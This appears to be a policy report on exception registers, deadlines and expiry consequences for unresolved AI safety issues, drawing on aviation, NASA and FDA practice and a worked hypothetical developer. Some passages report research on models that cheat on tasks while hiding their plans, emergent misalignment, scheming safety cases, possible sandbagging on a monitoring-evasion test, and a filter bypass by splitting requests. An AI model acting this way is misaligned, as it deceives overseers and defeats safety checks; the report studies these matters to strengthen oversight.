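Anthropic and OpenAI had the clearest rules on who else hears about a decision. Anthropic's two decision-makers had to share their decisions with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company. Staff could also report possible breaches of the framework anonymously. At OpenAI, a board committee could review leadership's decisions, and the board could reverse them. These rules offer more protection than NASA had when Lawrence Mulloy waived his own launch constraint six times without his superiors knowing. But no clause in the table sets an end date for an exception, so a risk that leadership accepts could stay accepted for as long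 as the model is in use.

Words such as "may" and "as appropriate" can let a company skip safety work without needing an exception. If a framework says that the company may bring in outside testers, the company can release a model without them and still be following the framework, so there is no exception to approve, record or review. Its exception register could be nearly empty even if the company regularly skipped safety work.

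Developers can also avoid an exception by changing the framework. xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final version, released the month after Grok 4, left them out. Stelling and colleagues also found that Google DeepMind once defined a threshold for automated AI research partly as a substantial acceleration, such as a doubling, from 2020 to 2024 rates. The next version of its framework referred only to "historical rates". Anthropic's dispute with METR shows that even a twofold threshold is hard to apply, but outsiders could at least argue about it. Without a number or a baseline period, they cannot tell how close the company is to the threshold.

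Such changes can be justified, because a company may have learned that its original threshold was badly chosen. California and New York now require large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. This should help outsiders judge the change, but a company could relax a rule, release a model under the new version the next day and explain why almost a month later.

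### Scoring twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues assessed the safety frameworks of all twelve companies that had published one after promising to at the 2024 Seoul summit. They drew up 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance, including who makes decisions and who checks them. One researcher scored the first three areas and another scored governance, both from 0 to 100 percent, and two more reviewed the results. Firm commitments scored higher than discretionary ones.

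Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33. G42, an AI company based in the United Arab Emirates, scored 24, Meta 21, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 16. Cohere was last with 8, and the median was 18. The researchers concluded that vague commitments often make it hard for outsiders to predict what a company will do or tell whether it has kept its word.

The scores are low partly because the criteria come from industries with decades of practice and set a demanding standard. The researchers calculated that a company that copied the best clause any of the twelve had written for each criterion would score 51 percent overall and 75 percent for governance, where the median was 20 percent. Companies could therefore improve their governance rules a lot by adopting clauses that others have already written.

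Several of the clauses worth copying are parts of an expiry regime. Microsoft promised to re-evaluate its models at least every six months, and G42 promised yearly external audits. NVIDIA described a "comprehensive repository of potential hazards" linked to the assets they affect, which seems like the start of a register. But none of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. The EU Code partly fills that gap by requiring signatories to have a disclosure procedure under which they can normally delay an evaluator's findings by no more than 30 business days.

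The study measures what companies wrote, so a careful company with a short framework can score worse than a careless one with a long framework. The researchers acknowledge this, and that companies may not keep their promises. The criteria also reward a company for having a threshold, even one too high to ever matter. Another rating project, AI Lab Watch, covers more than the frameworks and gives Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent.

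Small differences between companies' scores mean little. The paper gives G42's governance score as 38 percent in one place and 42 percent in another. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which is a reason to be cautious about G42's third place. The finding about vague wording is more reliable because readers can check it against the passages quoted in the paper.

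### Why developers want flexible wording

Developers have good reason to avoid firm commitments, because nobody yet knows which safeguards will work against some of the most serious risks, such as a model escaping human control. A company that commits to one method now may later have to either break its promise or use a method it no longer believes in.

Competition is another reason. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards. The world might be no safer if that company stopped and the others did not. But if every company measures its risk against the others, one company that lowers its standards gives the rest a reason to follow. Standards could then slip gradually, as they did with the shuttle's O-rings.

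Detailed promises also create legal risk, and the new state laws have increased it. In California, a company that promises a specific test and skips it could be fined up to $1 million, while one that promised only to consider the test probably would not be. Developers therefore have a reason to promise less. New York tries to limit this by requiring frameworks to describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic, though a detailed description can still leave the company a lot of discretion.

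These arguments support allowing exceptions more strongly than they support vague rules. Airlines also need flexibility, and they get it from a strict rule with a list of recorded, time-limited exceptions. A developer could similarly commit to finishing a test before release unless a named executive signs an exception that gives the reason, a compensating measure and an end date. If the framework included that procedure, a developer that followed it could arguably change its plans without breaking a promise, but it could no longer skip the test without leaving a record.

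## What the clock attaches to when AI models are replaced every few weeks

The deadline on an airline's exception applies to a broken part, which stays in the same aircraft until someone repairs it, but an AI model may be gone before its deadline arrives. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November 2026, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. If Google had given itself 120 days, the longest limit on the airline list, to fix a problem in the first of those models, it would have released the other three before half that time had passed.

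Release dates are also hard to predict. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported in September that Google's flagship Gemini 3.5 Pro had still not been released, although the company's chief executive had said it would arrive in June. A developer that promises to fix an issue in its next model could therefore take a few weeks or many months to do so.

### What a deadline could apply to

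The table compares six possible units of deferral.

| Unit | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Saved version of the weights | A fault in exactly the model that the developer tested | The same fault in the next version, and faults in the software around the model |
| Named model | Faults in something that users and regulators can recognise | Changes the developer makes under the same name, and successors with a new one |
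| Model family | Faults that related models share because of their training | The same fault in another family |
| Deployed product with its safeguards | Broken filters, new tools and longer reasoning time | The same model in a different product |
| Hazard | The same danger in any model or product | Dangers that nobody has described yet |
| Test method | Every result that relied on a faulty test | Problems that no test covers |

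A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how it responds. A saved version of the weights never changes, so it is the most precise unit to attach a deadline to, but even a little more training produces a different version. A name lasts longer but gives outsiders less information. When Google updated Deep Think in February, for example, it cited tests of Gemini 3 Pro, though the mode may already have been running on a newer model.

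Some faults lie outside a model's weights. Anthropic's biological weapons filters did not run on contractors' conversations for 11 months, during which the company released several models. The gap was in the software around all of them, so an entry for any one model would have been a poor way to track it. Similarly, if models can recognise a test because its questions are public, the developer needs to re-examine every model that passed it.

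For most other issues, the clock is best attached to the hazard, because a dangerous answer is just as dangerous whichever model gives it. The main difficulty is how broadly to describe the hazard. "Helps with biological weapons" is so broad that nobody could ever close the entry. A very narrow description can split one problem into many entries, as NASA found when one type of problem produced hundreds of shuttle waivers. A tester should be able to check the description, as with "gives dangerous biology advice when the request is in a rarely used language". The entry can then list every model and product that has the fault.

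### One issue, four models

Suppose a company finds that language fault in model A and allows 120 days to fix it. It releases model B on day 17, C on day 35 and D on day 49. All four models have the fault, and each replaces the last immediately. The table shows the deadline after each release under three rules.

| Day | Event | Clock restarts with each model | Clock ends when the model retires | Clock follows the hazard |
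|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Company finds the fault in A | Day 120 | Day 120 | Day 120 |
| 17 | B replaces A | Day 137 | No deadline | Day 120, 103 days left |
| 35 | C replaces B | Day 155 | No deadline | Day 120, 85 days left |
| 49 | D replaces C | Day 169 | No deadline | Day 120, 71 days left |

If the clock restarts with each model, the company's deadline has moved 49 days later by day 49. If it keeps releasing models at this pace, about one every 16 days, the deadline never arrives. Restarting a clock can be a way to evade a deadline, but here the ordinary release schedule has that effect even if nobody intends it.

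If the clock ends when the model retires, the issue disappears from the register on day 17. Retiring model A prevents it from causing further harm, but model B has the same fault and no entry, so the company has to discover the problem again. Developers also often keep older models available for business customers. The deadline would then still apply to model A, which few people use, but not to model D, which most people use.

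If the clock is attached to the hazard, the deadline stays at day 120 even when the company releases new models. On that day, the consequence applies to every model in use that still has the fault. For example, the company might have to block biology questions in the affected languages until it has a fix.

The people working on model D get only 71 days and may object to that, but the company has known about the fault since day 0 and could have fixed it in B or C. A model released on day 115 would have only five days left, which is a good reason to fix the fault before release. The FDA's experience with drug trials suggests that a company is most willing to do the work then.

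A new model can be a reason to bring the deadline forward. If model D knows much more biology than model A, the same fault is more dangerous and 71 days may be too long. The company should reconsider the deadline at each release, but should never extend it just because it has released a new model.

### Open problems in aircraft software

Aircraft manufacturers also reuse and change software, and regulators let them put it into service with known faults. EASA's *AMC 20-189 The Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2020) explains how to handle recorded problems that are still open when the regulator approves the product. If a problem could contribute to a major or worse failure, the manufacturer should resolve it before approval unless it can show that the problem's effect on safety is acceptable. FAA's *Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2022) contains nearly identical guidance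 for the US. Following either document is voluntary, but a European manufacturer that uses another method must show that the method is equally safe.

Several of these rules would suit AI developers. A company needs a way to share a problem report with the teams behind any other products the problem may affect. It must also look for the technical cause of any fault that affects how the product works, and for links between open reports.

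EASA gives an incomplete test as an example of something a manufacturer should not record as a mere lapse in procedure, which is a low-priority category. Nobody yet knows whether there is a safety problem behind the untested requirement, so the report belongs in a higher category until somebody finds out. An AI developer could adopt the same rule for a test of dangerous skills that it has not finished by release day.

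Suppliers have to be similarly cautious. A partial loss of thrust counts as a minor effect for an engine but could be much worse for the aircraft, so the engine maker should treat a fault that causes it as significant unless it can confirm that the effect on the aircraft is no more than minor. A developer that sells access to a model is in a similar position because it often does not know what its customers will connect the model to.

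Reused software keeps its old problems. Under a memorandum EASA proposed in 2011, a manufacturer reusing software had to reassess every open problem report for the new aircraft. It could reuse old test evidence only under certain conditions, including that the software had not changed and would run on the same type of computer in the same way. The memorandum gives the example of an air data computer from a propeller aircraft that flies below 14,500 feet. A manufacturer that installs it in a corporate jet flying at 50,000 feet cannot rely on the original approval, even if the software is identical.

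The 2011 proposal was firmer about ending deferrals than the current guidance is. It called for a limit on how many problems a manufacturer could defer beyond certification and a way to set a time limit for resolving them. The record of each problem included the date it was opened and a scheduled closure date, neither of which is in the summary of open reports that EASA now asks for. Current practice is therefore a better model for passing problems on to the next product than for getting them fixed.

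When engineers change part of a conventional program, such as aircraft software, they can trace which other parts the change affects and retest only those. Further training can alter weights throughout an AI model, and developers have no reliable way to identify which behaviour is unchanged. They can therefore carry over less of their old evidence than an aircraft manufacturer can.

### Changes agreed in advance

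The FDA, which regulates medical devices as well as drugs, has another way to deal with products that keep changing. The maker of an AI device, such as software that looks for tumours in scans, can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. Congress explicitly authorised these plans in December 2022, in the same law that reformed accelerated approval.

The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will test each one and how they could affect the device's safety and effectiveness. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the agreed tests. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

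This way, any argument about which tests to repeat is settled before anyone has a release date to defend. An AI developer could write a similar plan for its models. It might agree with an outside reviewer to repeat the cybersecurity tests for any model with longer reasoning time, and to run a new round of jailbreaks against any new filter.

The approach would cover less of what a general-purpose model can do. A tumour detector has one intended use, so its maker can say in advance what a good update looks like. A developer training a new general-purpose model may not know which skills it will gain, and some of the most important tests are for skills nobody planned. A plan could set minimum tests for each kind of change, but it could not replace a broad assessment of a much more capable model.

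### When a changed model counts as new

California law leaves much of this decision to developers. SB 53 requires a safety report for each new frontier model and each "substantially modified version" of an existing one, but large developers describe in their own safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. A company could set a high threshold and release a long series of updates without a report, though it would have to publish its method, so outsiders could criticise it.

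In the EU, renaming an updated model doesn't make it a new model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that a model's life starts with its large pre-training run, the main stage of training on a huge amount of data. Later development by the same company, including fine-tuning (further training for a narrower purpose), counts as part of the same model. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) interprets the rule the same way. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* adds that the legal duties continue when the model is changed after release.

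The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a new pre-training run as the start of a new model. This definition would be a fairly good basis for tracking issues across a model family. Its weakness is that the model counts as new in law even if the developer reuses the fine-tuning data or filters that caused a fault in the old one. The guidelines are not binding, although the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

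When another company modifies the model, however, that company takes on a provider's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. This threshold spares small firms a lot of paperwork, but it is a poor guide to whether old safety tests still apply. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, describes institutions whose fine-tuning quickly changed a model's capabilities with far less computing power.

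The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists material changes to a model among the grounds for updating its safety report. These include changes caused by further training, new tools or more computing power when people use the model. A mode such as Deep Think could therefore require an updated report even if the weights have not changed.

The Code's six-monthly update is less useful here, because a model replaced by a better one after a few weeks will probably never need it. The new model needs its own full assessment, but the rule on updates does not require the company to list the issues it left unresolved in the old model.

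### Small updates that add up

Companies' frameworks use different triggers for new tests. Google's depends on how much the model has improved, and Microsoft's on how much time has passed. Anthropic's framework combined the two approaches until February 2026. It required a full assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one fully assessed, or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated.

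It is better to compare each model with the last fully tested one than with the previous release. Suppose a company repeats its full safety tests whenever a model's score on an ability measure rises by more than 10 percent, and each release raises the score by 8 percent. If the company compares each model with the one before, it never has to repeat the tests, even though the score is 47 percent higher after five releases (1.08^5 ≈ 1.47). If it uses the last fully tested model instead, it has to repeat them at the second release, when the score is almost 17 percent higher.

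The standard for O-ring damage on the shuttle drifted this way. Frequent AI releases make such drift more likely, because a company that releases a model every three weeks usually makes smaller changes each time.

### Borrowing another model's tests

The Code also lets a company do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. To qualify for a particular risk, the new model must meet three conditions:

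1. The company does not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause that kind of harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the old one on relevant quick tests of ability, apart from negligible differences and small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
3. The company knows of no other difference, for example in the model's design or safeguards, that could materially increase the risk.

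The company must also leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors. If the model qualifies, the company does not need outside evaluators for that risk. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that trains large, medium and small models together. The developer could show that the largest is safe and apply similar safeguards to the others.

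This is a sensible way to save effort on smaller models, but it should rarely help with a new flagship, which companies usually release because it is more capable. The third condition matters most, because a less capable model can still have weaker safeguards.

Samwald and colleagues also allow comparison with an older model that has not passed a full assessment, provided it was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 and the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. If the older model later no longer qualifies as a safe comparison, the company has six months to find another or do the tests it skipped. By then, the company may have replaced the newer model several times.

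A developer that relies on an older model's passing test results for a newer model should also carry over every open issue, with its original deadline. If the models are similar enough for a pass to carry over, they probably share faults too. The developer should remove an issue only when there is evidence that the newer model does not have it.

Sometimes the old evidence turns out to be wrong. A draft FAA policy covers manufacturers that want to reuse approved data that is, or may be, invalid. AI developers need a similar rule, because a mistake in one test can affect every later model that relied on the result.

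### What retraining does to a fault

Further training can remove a fault, hide it or introduce a new one. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers to selected questions unrelated to code about 20 percent of the time, while the original model never did. A developer that repeated only its coding tests would have missed the change.

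*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found that training an emergently misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore its normal behaviour. This is encouraging for developers who know what is wrong and can test for it.

Hidden faults are harder to deal with. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, studied a model that cheated on programming tasks and often stated its plans in its written reasoning. When they penalised it for reasoning about cheating, it learned to stop writing down the plans but still cheated at a significant rate. A register that tracked only the suspicious reasoning would have shown the problem as fixed.

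These experiments show that a developer cannot assume retraining has fixed a problem, even when the original warning sign has gone. Newer models also do not always have stronger safeguards, as GPT-4.1's jailbreak score showed. None of the experiments followed a fault through a series of releases, so they do not show how often faults survive from one commercial model to the next.

### When to close an inherited issue

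If model A has a fault, the developer should assume that its successor, model B, has it too until a test shows otherwise. A clean result for A is much weaker evidence about B, because the training in between may have introduced a fault. This means extra work, but much of it takes little effort, since a developer can keep the test that revealed each old fault and run it automatically on every new model.

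One clean test run may not be enough to show that a new model lacks the old model's fault. Suppose model A gave the dangerous answer in 5 percent of attempts. If model B has the same fault at the same rate, 20 independent attempts would all be clean about 36 percent of the time, since 0.95^20 ≈ 0.36. The tester needs 59 clean attempts to reduce that chance to below 5 percent, or 299 if the original rate was 1 percent. The attempts should also include new wordings of the prompt.

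Old evidence can sometimes close an issue without a new test. If the fault was in a filter that the developer has since replaced, checking that the new filter is running may be enough for a second model with the same abilities. It would not be enough for a more capable model, which might phrase dangerous advice in ways the filter does not recognise. If the fault was a dangerous skill, a clearly weaker model may not have it. If nobody understood the original result, the issue should stay open even if the next model's result is clean, because the cause is still unknown.

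EASA calls a problem "resolved" when someone has corrected it and verified the correction, and "closed" only after a formal review confirms this. An AI developer could likewise mark the language fault as resolved when model C passes, and close it only if model D also passes. If D fails, the issue is open again and still due on day 120.

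## An exception register for an AI developer, worked through

A developer that carries a fault's deadline over from one model to the next needs to record that deadline in a central register. Researchers have proposed several parts of such a register for AI, though mostly for other purposes.

### Published proposals

Some of the proposals come from work on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl, Sett and colleagues sketched a safety case that can expire. The developer states how much improvement the argument allows for, such as a year of expected progress in the software and prompts around the model, and must write a new case once the model has improved by that much. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work,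 even in industries that have used them for decades.

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined a published argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. They recommend that reviewers list every open doubt and check that someone has assessed and accepted the risk of those that remain. Google DeepMind had listed doubts about its argument, but Barrett and colleagues found no estimate of the risk and no explanation of why it was acceptable. They also want developers to justify how long a safety case stays valid, because developers are usually working to improve some of the abilities that the case assumes the model lacks.

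Many doubts are more about the world around a model than the model itself. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) suggests managing these doubts by monitoring the safety case after release.

The proposal closest to an exception register covers things that a decision-maker does not understand. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the person approving a release lists each gap in their understanding, then judges how well they understand the matter and whether their decision depends on understanding it. If it does, they must close the gap, give good grounds for trusting someone else who understands the matter, or not make the decision. The researchers tried the method on two scenarios, one about an invented robotics company, but have not yet tested any decision-maker's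 understanding.

Other proposals deal with reports from outside a company. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when a flaw could affect both companies' models. Its own system lets someone send one report to several developers and public databases at once. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends letting organisations subscribe to reports by tag, so that Meta, for example, would hear of any flaw tagged with one of its models. Either system could alert a developer to an issue, but the developer would still have to give it an owner and a deadline.

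### Three entries

The register below combines these ideas with the deadlines and automatic consequences used in other industries. It is hypothetical, and Larkfield, the AI developer in the example, is invented, as are all its figures.

Larkfield releases Model 1 on 11 January with two critical issues unresolved. An outside tester reports a third on 8 February. The table shows each entry as it stands on the day it is opened.

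| Field | Unfinished test | Safeguard weakness | Unexplained result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | Testers have run 22 of 40 hacking tasks in the extended reasoning mode | A tester got past the biology filter by splitting a request over many messages | The model scores lower than its weaker predecessor on a test of evading monitoring |
| Hazard | Breaks into company networks for an attacker | Gives weapons advice when a request is split up | Hides harmful actions when working unsupervised |
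| Affected models | Model 1, extended reasoning mode only | Model 1 and two older models with the same filter | Model 1, and its successors until tests show otherwise |
| Evidence missing | Results of 18 tasks | Whether a new filter stops other versions of the trick | Whether the model lacks the skill or held back |
| Compensating measure | Only 2,000 vetted business customers can use the mode | Staff review long biology conversations every day | A person must approve any change the model makes to training or monitoring code |
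| Owner | Head of capability testing | Head of safeguards | Head of alignment research |
| Severity | Critical | Critical | Critical, judged by the worst plausible explanation |
| Start date | 11 January | 8 February | 11 January |
| Expiry date | 10 February | 10 March | 12 March |
| Extensions used | None | None, and none allowed | None |
| Who may close it | A tester from another team | The tester who found it | An outside reviewer |
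| Consequence at expiry | Larkfield switches off the mode | Only vetted institutions can ask advanced biology questions | Larkfield cannot release a new model |

The entry for affected models needs more than a name. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need to know the model's version and how the user accessed it, since the same model may run on a website and inside other companies' products. Most of the reporting systems requested only the model's name or provided an open text box for the other details.

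Larkfield allows 30 days to resolve a critical issue with a known fix, 60 days for a critical issue without one, and 90 days for anything less severe. The chief risk officer, who has no responsibility for release dates, can extend a deadline once, and after that only the board can. Deadlines for weaknesses in safeguards against weapons cannot be extended, as with the strictest repairs on the airline list. These lengths are a judgement, because no evidence from AI shows what the right ones would be.

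Short deadlines could lead to shallow tests. The review of DeepMind's safety case took six people about one day a week for three months, for only one round of comments. Nobody could do the same work properly in 30 days at that pace. Larkfield therefore defers a test only if it is already running on release day, and fixes the number of tasks and the pass mark in advance so that the team cannot meet the deadline by doing less. Some evidence supports the first rule, since drug companies finished confirmatory trials sooner when the trials were already under way at approval. The second rule is common sense. England's four-hour target did some good even when hospitals gamed it, but a hurried safety test could make a dangerous model look safe.

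The unexplained result raises a different objection, that nobody can guarantee to finish research by a set date. The 60-day limit is a deadline for a decision, and Larkfield may decide that the question is still open. Larkfield cannot use the second of the three options that Barrett and colleagues give, because nobody understands the result well enough to be relied on. It can find the answer or hold the model back. It can also change the decision so that less depends on the answer, which is why a person has to approve the model's changes to sensitive code. This reply rests mostly on judgement. The nearest precedent is the security exception for a flaw with no patch.

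### Six months on the register

Larkfield starts the year with 12 open issues, none of them critical.

| Month | Opened | Closed | Open at month's end | Critical issues among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 9 | 3 | 18 | 2 |
| February | 6 | 5 | 19 | 2 |
| March | 4 | 7 | 16 | 2 |
| April | 3 | 6 | 13 | 1 |
| May | 10 | 4 | 19 | 3 |
| June | 4 | 8 | 15 | 1 |

On 3 February the head of capability testing asks for 30 more days to finish the hacking tasks, because the testers have moved on to Model 2. The chief risk officer refuses because the request contains no new evidence about the danger and Larkfield caused the delay by moving the testers. Two of them return to Model 1 and finish on 9 February, a day before the deadline. Model 1's score is below the level that would require stronger safeguards, and a tester from another team closes the entry. The work on Model 2 starts a week late.

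On 2 March the safeguards team proposes closing the entry for the filter weakness, because a new filter stops the tester's original conversation. The tester tries 60 new versions of the conversation and seven get through, so the entry stays open. The exception expires at the end of 10 March, and the restriction on advanced biology questions starts automatically for all three affected models. Students and researchers outside the vetted institutions lose a useful feature for just over three weeks. Larkfield restores it on 2 April, after a rebuilt filter has stopped 300 new attempts in a row.

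By 12 March the alignment team has built a version of the monitoring test that looks more like ordinary work. The model scores slightly higher on it, which fits either explanation. The chief risk officer grants 60 more days because the team has new evidence and a plan for another experiment. On 11 May the team still can't tell which explanation is right, so the decision goes to the board. The board allows another 60 days on condition that an outside group can run its own tests on the model. At the end of June the issue is still open, after 170 days.

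This sequence looks uncomfortably like the US Navy's in Japan, where every request for more time was reasonable by itself. Larkfield has two advantages. Each extension depends on a new experiment, and the approval rule slows the company's own researchers every day, which gives them a reason to want an answer. That might not be enough. If the experiments stop producing anything new, the board should treat the restriction as permanent.

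Larkfield also has a cap, which bars it from releasing a new model if that would leave more than three critical issues open. In late April it has one open, the unexplained result, and expects Model 2 to add three more. It therefore moves the release from 4 May to 18 May so that it can finish one of the missing tests first. By mid-June it has closed the two critical issues that Model 2 added.

### What the board, an auditor and the public would see

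| Reader | On 15 March, about the filter weakness | At the end of June |
|---|---|---|
| Board | The full entry except for the exact method, the rejected closure and the cost of the restriction | All critical entries, the age of every open issue, and five extension requests, of which four were granted |
| Auditor | Everything, including the tester's conversations and the results for the failed fix | All 33 closures with their evidence, and the raw test logs |
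| Public | A notice that Larkfield has restricted advanced biology questions while it repairs a safeguard | 15 open issues, one of them critical and open for 170 days, and a general description of the repaired weakness |

The most useful figures for the board are probably those on how long issues stay open. Larkfield opens an average of six issues a month and has about 17 open at a time, so by Little's law an issue stays open for nearly three months on average. The board should also ask about the four granted extensions, because a refusal rate of one in five could mean either that the requests were good or that the approver was lenient.

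The auditor looks for missing entries by comparing the register with the test logs, then rechecks all four critical closures and ten of the other 29. In one of the ten, the team had tested a fix on Model 1 but not on an older model that some businesses still use. Larkfield reopens that issue in July and keeps its original start date.

A list of unrepaired weaknesses would be valuable to attackers. Longpre and colleagues warn of this danger, and their system does not store the reports that pass through it. A company has to store its own reports, but it can keep the exact method of attack in a separate file that few people can open. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case similarly recommend that a developer with sensitive evidence say that it exists and what part it plays in the argument, and show it to trusted reviewers where possible. Even so, attackers can learn from Larkfield's notice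 in March that something is wrong with its biology filter. That risk seems acceptable for the sake of closing the gap, though for some weaknesses the company might reasonably delay the notice until the restriction is in place everywhere.

After an accident, lawyers could also use an entry in the register to prove that Larkfield knew about the danger. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that good records more often protect a company. US courts judge negligence by what would have been reasonable, which can be stricter than common practice. In a 1932 case, for example, a court faulted a tugboat for having no working radio receiver, although tugs commonly went without one. The paper also cites interviews with judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear industry, which suggest that thorough documentation can reduce a company's liability and make insurance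 easier to get.

This is real evidence, but it comes from another industry and concerns companies that acted on what they recorded. If Larkfield left a critical entry untouched for a year, the register would probably help the plaintiff, as it should. Larkfield would still be at risk without a register, since a court could find evidence of the same knowledge in emails and test results. Fear of lawsuits could encourage the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge that Kierans and colleagues describe in Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster.

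### Choosing what happens at expiry

| Consequence | Does it reduce the danger? | Cost to the developer | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to the board | Not by itself | Very low | Every missed date, together with something stronger |
| Public disclosure | Not by itself, and details can help attackers | Mainly to its reputation | Late reports and late tests |
| Restricted access | Yes, for the feature or users concerned | Some lost sales | Weak safeguards, or an untested feature |
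| No new release | Not in models already in use | Potentially high | Unexplained results, and late work that competes with the next launch for staff |
| Withdrawal | Yes, unless others have copies | Very high | Severe dangers that no restriction can contain |

The evidence against relying on notice alone is fairly strong. NASA's headquarters knew about the O-ring erosion and let the shuttle keep flying. Withdrawal is so severe that a company will try hard to avoid it, as the makers of Makena did. A developer that has published its model's weights also cannot withdraw the model, since anyone may have kept a copy.

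Restricted access is usually the best default because it addresses the danger directly and the company can tolerate it. But the developer has to build and test the switch before release, because a restriction that takes engineers three weeks to write is not automatic. For the unexplained result, Larkfield already restricts the model's use, so it needs a further consequence. Blocking the next release puts pressure on the people who set priorities.

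A leading developer has reported holding back releases. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), describing several pauses. The company had stopped general releases of new frontier models because its filters against misuse were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

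Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the company's security and the model's alignment. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident prompted the delay and that the company would wait longer if necessary. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff to other work, including alignment, but kept its existing models available.

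These pauses are good evidence that a developer can bear two of the consequences in the table, restricted access and no new release, but they are not evidence about withdrawal. Anthropic chose when to stop and decides for itself when its filters are good enough, whereas a consequence at expiry has to work when the company would prefer to carry on. Outsiders also cannot easily tell how much the training delay set Anthropic back. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway.

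The delay may also have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had modelled the delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate is low largely because research continues while the training run is delayed. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

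A shorter pause could do more if it applied to research. Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to improve future ones. Lifland's group estimates that doing this throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. These estimates come from a speculative model with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that if the exception for Larkfield's unexplained result ever expires, the company should also stop using Model 1 in its research, because blocking a release would not affect that work.

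Competition is the hardest objection to answer. *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July 2026, describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. If Larkfield restricts biology questions and a rival with a weaker filter does not, some customers will switch, and the danger may move with them.

There is little evidence on how much a pause harms a developer. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news of its pauses, so investors at least did not treat them as a disaster. But a single day's share price is weak evidence, and Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Larkfield's register disrupted its work much less, causing a two-week delay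 and a few weeks without one feature. We can only guess whether a real company would find that tolerable.

Amodei argues that good practices spread because job candidates tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, and those companies then take an interest in the same practice. This is plausible, but he has an obvious interest in the claim, and a register is a weaker selling point to recruits than most. A law requiring every large developer to keep a register would be more dependable. It would remove most of a company's disadvantage against domestic competitors, though not against developers abroad.
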